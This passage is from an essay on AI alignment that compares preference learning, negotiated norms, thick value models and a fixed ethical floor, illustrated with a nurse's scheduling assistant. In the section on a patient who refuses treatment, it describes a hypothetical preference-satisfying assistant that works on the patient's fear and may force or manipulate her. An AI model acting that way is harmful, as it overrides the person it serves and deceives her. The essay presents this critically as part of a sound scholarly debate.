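People can agree to a norm under pressure, just as they can accept a shift. Suppose the hospital calls a meeting to decide how scheduling assistants should behave, and the manager proposes that the assistants accept shifts by default. Every nurse dislikes the idea, but none wants to be the first to object, so they approve it unanimously. A secret ballot would help, provided the nurses also had a say in what was on it.

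Disadvantage is harder to remove, because people who can walk away from a deal get more out of it. Suppose Nadia and Ruth must agree how to divide the ten hours of agency cover, and each hour is worth the same to both. Ruth could go back to her old ward, which is worth as much to her as four hours of cover. Nadia has nowhere else to go. John Nash's standard bargaining rule picks the split that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. If Ruth gets *x* hours, that product is (x − 4)(10 − x), which is highest when *x* is 7. Ruth therefore gets seven hours and Nadia gets three, and both are better off than with no deal.

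Zhi-Xuan and colleagues anticipate this. They say the starting position must be fair, or each person must have grounds for the norm that nobody could reasonably reject. They also call for social and political institutions that make free agreement possible. If neither nurse had anywhere else to go, Nash's rule would give them five hours each. But someone has to decide which starting position is fair, and in this example that choice accounts for the whole difference between three hours and five.

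One of their suggestions for judging harm is that developers consult the people a system affects most, who would include Nadia. Another is to give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. This would favour Ruth over Nadia, because people who have adapted to having little tend to object weakly.

When people can't agree, the researchers suggest using norms they would hypothetically agree to. This raises the same difficulty as idealised preferences, because designers have to decide what the imagined negotiators know and have experienced. The researchers also point out that people often lose little by using separate systems. That works for two people who want different writing assistants, but not for Nadia and Ruth, because they share a rota.

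### A patient who refuses treatment

In *Humanity Compatible*, Wright (2023) agrees with Russell that machines should learn what people want, but disagrees about what machines should look for. Following Immanuel Kant, Wright argues that people can act for moral reasons as well as to satisfy preferences, and that this capacity is the basis of their rights.

Wright compares two assistants using the example of a patient who refuses a treatment because she is afraid of the pain, even though she knows the treatment would be good for her.

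| | Preference-satisfying assistant | Kantian assistant |
|---|---|---|
| How it interprets the refusal | She "really" wants the treatment | She wants to be well, but has not chosen the treatment |
| What it does first | Works on her fear so that she will accept treatment | Respects her refusal |
| What it does next | May force or manipulate her or, if she strongly objects to that, treats her like a child refusing medicine | Helps her to overcome her fear |

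Both assistants might spend an afternoon talking to the patient about pain relief, but they differ if she still refuses. The first has a reason to keep pushing, because it values her choice only as a means to her overall good.

Wright overstates the case in saying that the economic account can explain the refusal only as a mistake that better information would correct. The hyperbolic model describes people who know what is better for them and still give in to a more immediate reward. But a learner using that model would treat the refusal as a lapse to correct for, and would give it no authority of its own unless designers added a rule, such as the lexical priority proposed for shutdown instructions.

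The case is also simpler than Nadia's, because Wright stipulates what is good for the patient and why she refuses. If she refuses because her family disapproves of the treatment, an assistant that respects her will could end up enforcing her family's will instead, so it would need a way to tell when a refusal is her own. If she has never had decent medical care, she may refuse because she expects so little from doctors. She would then have no fear to overcome, but she wouldn't know that the treatment would help. The Kantian assistant could give her the facts but would have to accept her answer, even if years of neglect had shaped it.

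### Richer models of values and institutions

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that records of preferences mix values with addictions, fads and social pressure. Economists can exclude choices made under addiction or without full information, but they need a standard from outside the preferences to decide what counts as a distortion.

One alternative to preferences is a "thick" model of value, which would record what someone cares about and why, and how her values support each other. It should separate values from passing tastes, represent values that people share, and apply to situations nobody has discussed. Proponents of thick models think written constitutions for AI are too loose because they don't define what a value is. In one example, a user asks about health, and the assistant works out that she means vitality and joy, not the longest possible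 life.

They also want to align institutions along with AI systems. A user's wish for connection becomes an engagement metric in a recommender system, then a count of daily users for the company, then quarterly revenue for investors. Similarly, Nadia's wish to look after patients well could become "shifts filled" in the rota software and a vacancy rate in the hospital's reports. Even if an assistant understood her perfectly, the hospital would still use those numbers to plan the rota.

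This proposal does more than the others to address the causes of pressure and adaptation, because a hospital with enough nurses would have less need for either. But Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations.

Asking people for their reasons doesn't remove the pressure on how they answer, either. Nadia may say she works nights because nurses look after one another, since that is what her colleagues expect to hear. The researchers list responsibility and community among the values most people would recognise, so a thick model could record her fear of disapproval as a commitment to them. If she has adapted to her rota, that may have shaped her reasons too.

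### A fixed floor

In the workshop paper *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) share the doubts about preferences but don't trust negotiation to replace them. They argue that if the negotiators hold bad values, the procedure may endorse those values. They propose a minimum standard that no majority can lower. Under this standard, an AI system pursues competence within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and refuses if no useful answer meets all three.

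Above the floor, the system should adapt to people. It can match their language and customs, and follow them on real trade-offs such as growth against conservation. One reply to the objection that the floor reflects one culture is that each part has a test other than popularity. Forecasts and calibration tests can check accuracy, and results can check competence. Honesty means that the system's stated confidence matches its internal probabilities. Lawfulness here means applying rules predictably and impartially, and does not imply that every law is just.

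Kazeev and Phan also argue that some preferences are rational adaptations to exploitative institutions, and warn that an AI that served these preferences would entrench those institutions. They cite surveys in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt in which about nine in ten people said that getting a job through personal connections was common. But people can call a practice common without wanting it. They also cite a more relevant figure: fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable.

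The floor would protect Nadia in some ways. Her assistant couldn't falsely tell her that she must accept a shift, or flatter her about how well she copes. It also couldn't exaggerate the dangers of night work to make her rest, because Kazeev and Phan rule out deceiving people even for their own good.

But an assistant can describe a night shift accurately and book it lawfully and competently while pressure or adaptation still shapes what a nurse asks for. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines how to measure competence, so the assistant's main task still depends on what she wants. The floor could also be hardest on people with little power. A nurse who fears her manager may want the assistant to invent a family commitment as an excuse, and the assistant would have to refuse.

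### Russell's reply, and preferences as evidence

Russell wants machines to predict each person's preferences. He thinks installing values in them is a mistake, because getting the values wrong could be catastrophic. Gardels had argued that AI must recognise plural and incommensurate values, and later published Russell's answer. Russell says that if a machine maximises the sum of everyone's utilities, its decisions about any group will reflect that group's values. When groups conflict, there will be trade-offs whoever makes the decision. He adds that machines could resolve most moral dilemmas wrongly without catastrophe, because a dilemma has good arguments on both sides.

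This answers the charge that Russell would impose one set of values on everybody, but not the problem of incommensurability, because summing preferences requires each person to have a utility function and the machine to compare them. Russell also says that when one person's religious belief requires killing another, the other's right to life trumps that belief "every time". A sum can't guarantee this, because if the victim's life counts for a million and each believer's satisfaction counts for one, the sum favours killing him once there are more than a million believers. To guarantee the right to life, the machine would need a norm that takes priority over the sum.

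Russell and his critics may be closer in practice than this suggests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences can serve as proxies for people's values without being the target of alignment. Nadia's choices would still be useful evidence, alongside her private answers, her old requests and how well she sleeps. Suppose she accepts more nights while sleeping worse. An assistant that tries to match her choices will raise its estimate of how much she likes nights. If it instead treats her choices as evidence of how her life is going, it will notice that they conflict with her worsening sleep, and can ask her about it.

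An assistant that treats preferences as evidence still needs a choice model to interpret them, and still has to allow for pressure, adaptation and its own influence. Somebody also has to decide what the preferences are evidence of. If the hospital decides alone, it may define a good assistant as one that fills the rota. Nadia would need to be able to read the standard her assistant follows, and to challenge it without her manager or colleagues knowing.
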